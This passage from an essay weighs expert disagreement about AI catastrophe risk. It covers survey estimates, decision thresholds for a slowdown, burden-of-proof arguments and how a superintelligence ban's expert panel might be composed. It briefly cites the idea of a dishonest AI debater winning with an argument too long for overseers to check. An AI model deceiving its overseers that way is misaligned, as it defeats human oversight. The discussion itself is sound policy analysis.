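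People on both sides pay attention to opinion, but mainly within their own camp. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its members' own peers would change their minds. That can be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen something new. But it can also keep a whole group from changing its view, because each member is waiting for the others to change first.

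An outsider isn't a peer of either side and has more reason to defer, but still has to choose which experts to defer to. Hanania observes that people can generally trust an expert consensus, but that there is none here. A quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

It may help to look to experts for explanations, so that a listener can weigh their reasons and not only their reputations. Irving can describe how a dishonest debater wins with an argument too long to check, and a listener can take that seriously without adopting his 50% estimate. Leike can describe how a model behaved better after his team removed some of its training data.

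Relying on one's own reading is also risky, because a well-written essay can seem conclusive until one reads the reply. Long arguments are also weaker than they seem, because small chances of error add up over many steps. This applies to a detailed story of catastrophe as much as to the plan in which each AI aligns the next.

### Acting before anyone agrees

People need to settle a disagreement about risk before they act only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. Suppose a slowdown would remove a fifth of whatever risk exists, and society would accept its drawbacks to avoid half a percentage point of risk. Anyone who puts the risk above 2.5% should then support the slowdown, whether they say 5% or 50%. The median sceptic from the 2023 collaboration, at 0.12%, should oppose it.

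One of the sceptics similarly said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both are far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if this kind of reasoning treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any measure, which resembles Pascal's argument for believing in God. Treating extinction as extremely but finitely bad avoids the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on a probability that nobody can justify well.

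When the estimates are this poor, much depends on who has to prove their case. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that a government needs stronger justification when it restricts something before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning defences across society that work whoever builds the AI. They point out that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no such bottleneck.

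Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, so a company that wants to build it should first have to show otherwise. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* reaches a milder conclusion from weaker premises. Its premises are that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away or that humanity would long survive it, and that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. This argument doesn't require trusting any particular expert, but it supports caution and research more clearly than it supports a ban.

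A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* points out that people were already discussing machine intelligence in the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace cautioned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Anyone who worried then that artificial superintelligence had even a small chance of arriving within five years would have worried needlessly. The comparison is a useful warning about excitement, but Babbage never finished his machine, while today's systems already do much of their developers' programming.

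The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, also places the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". As long as experts remain divided, nobody may build superintelligence under the Statement, while companies may generally continue under Kapoor and Narayanan's approach.

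The Statement doesn't define a broad consensus. Suppose it meant that nine in ten members of an expert panel each put the chance of a safe result at 99% or more. Respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey would have fallen far short of that, because just over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general. Panel members would also have to agree on more than alignment, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could be unsafe if a thief could copy it or a government could use it to crush its opponents.

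The panel's membership would matter as much as it did for the average of five experts. If 11 of 100 members believed, like Großmann, that nobody can ever certify an AI's behaviour in general, the ban would be permanent whatever researchers discovered. If the organisers chose only people who share LeCun's view of takeover, the panel might lift the ban at its first meeting. A workable rule would need to fix the membership in advance and state which test results the members would accept. Those results would have to come from weaker systems, since the ban would prevent anyone from testing a superintelligence.
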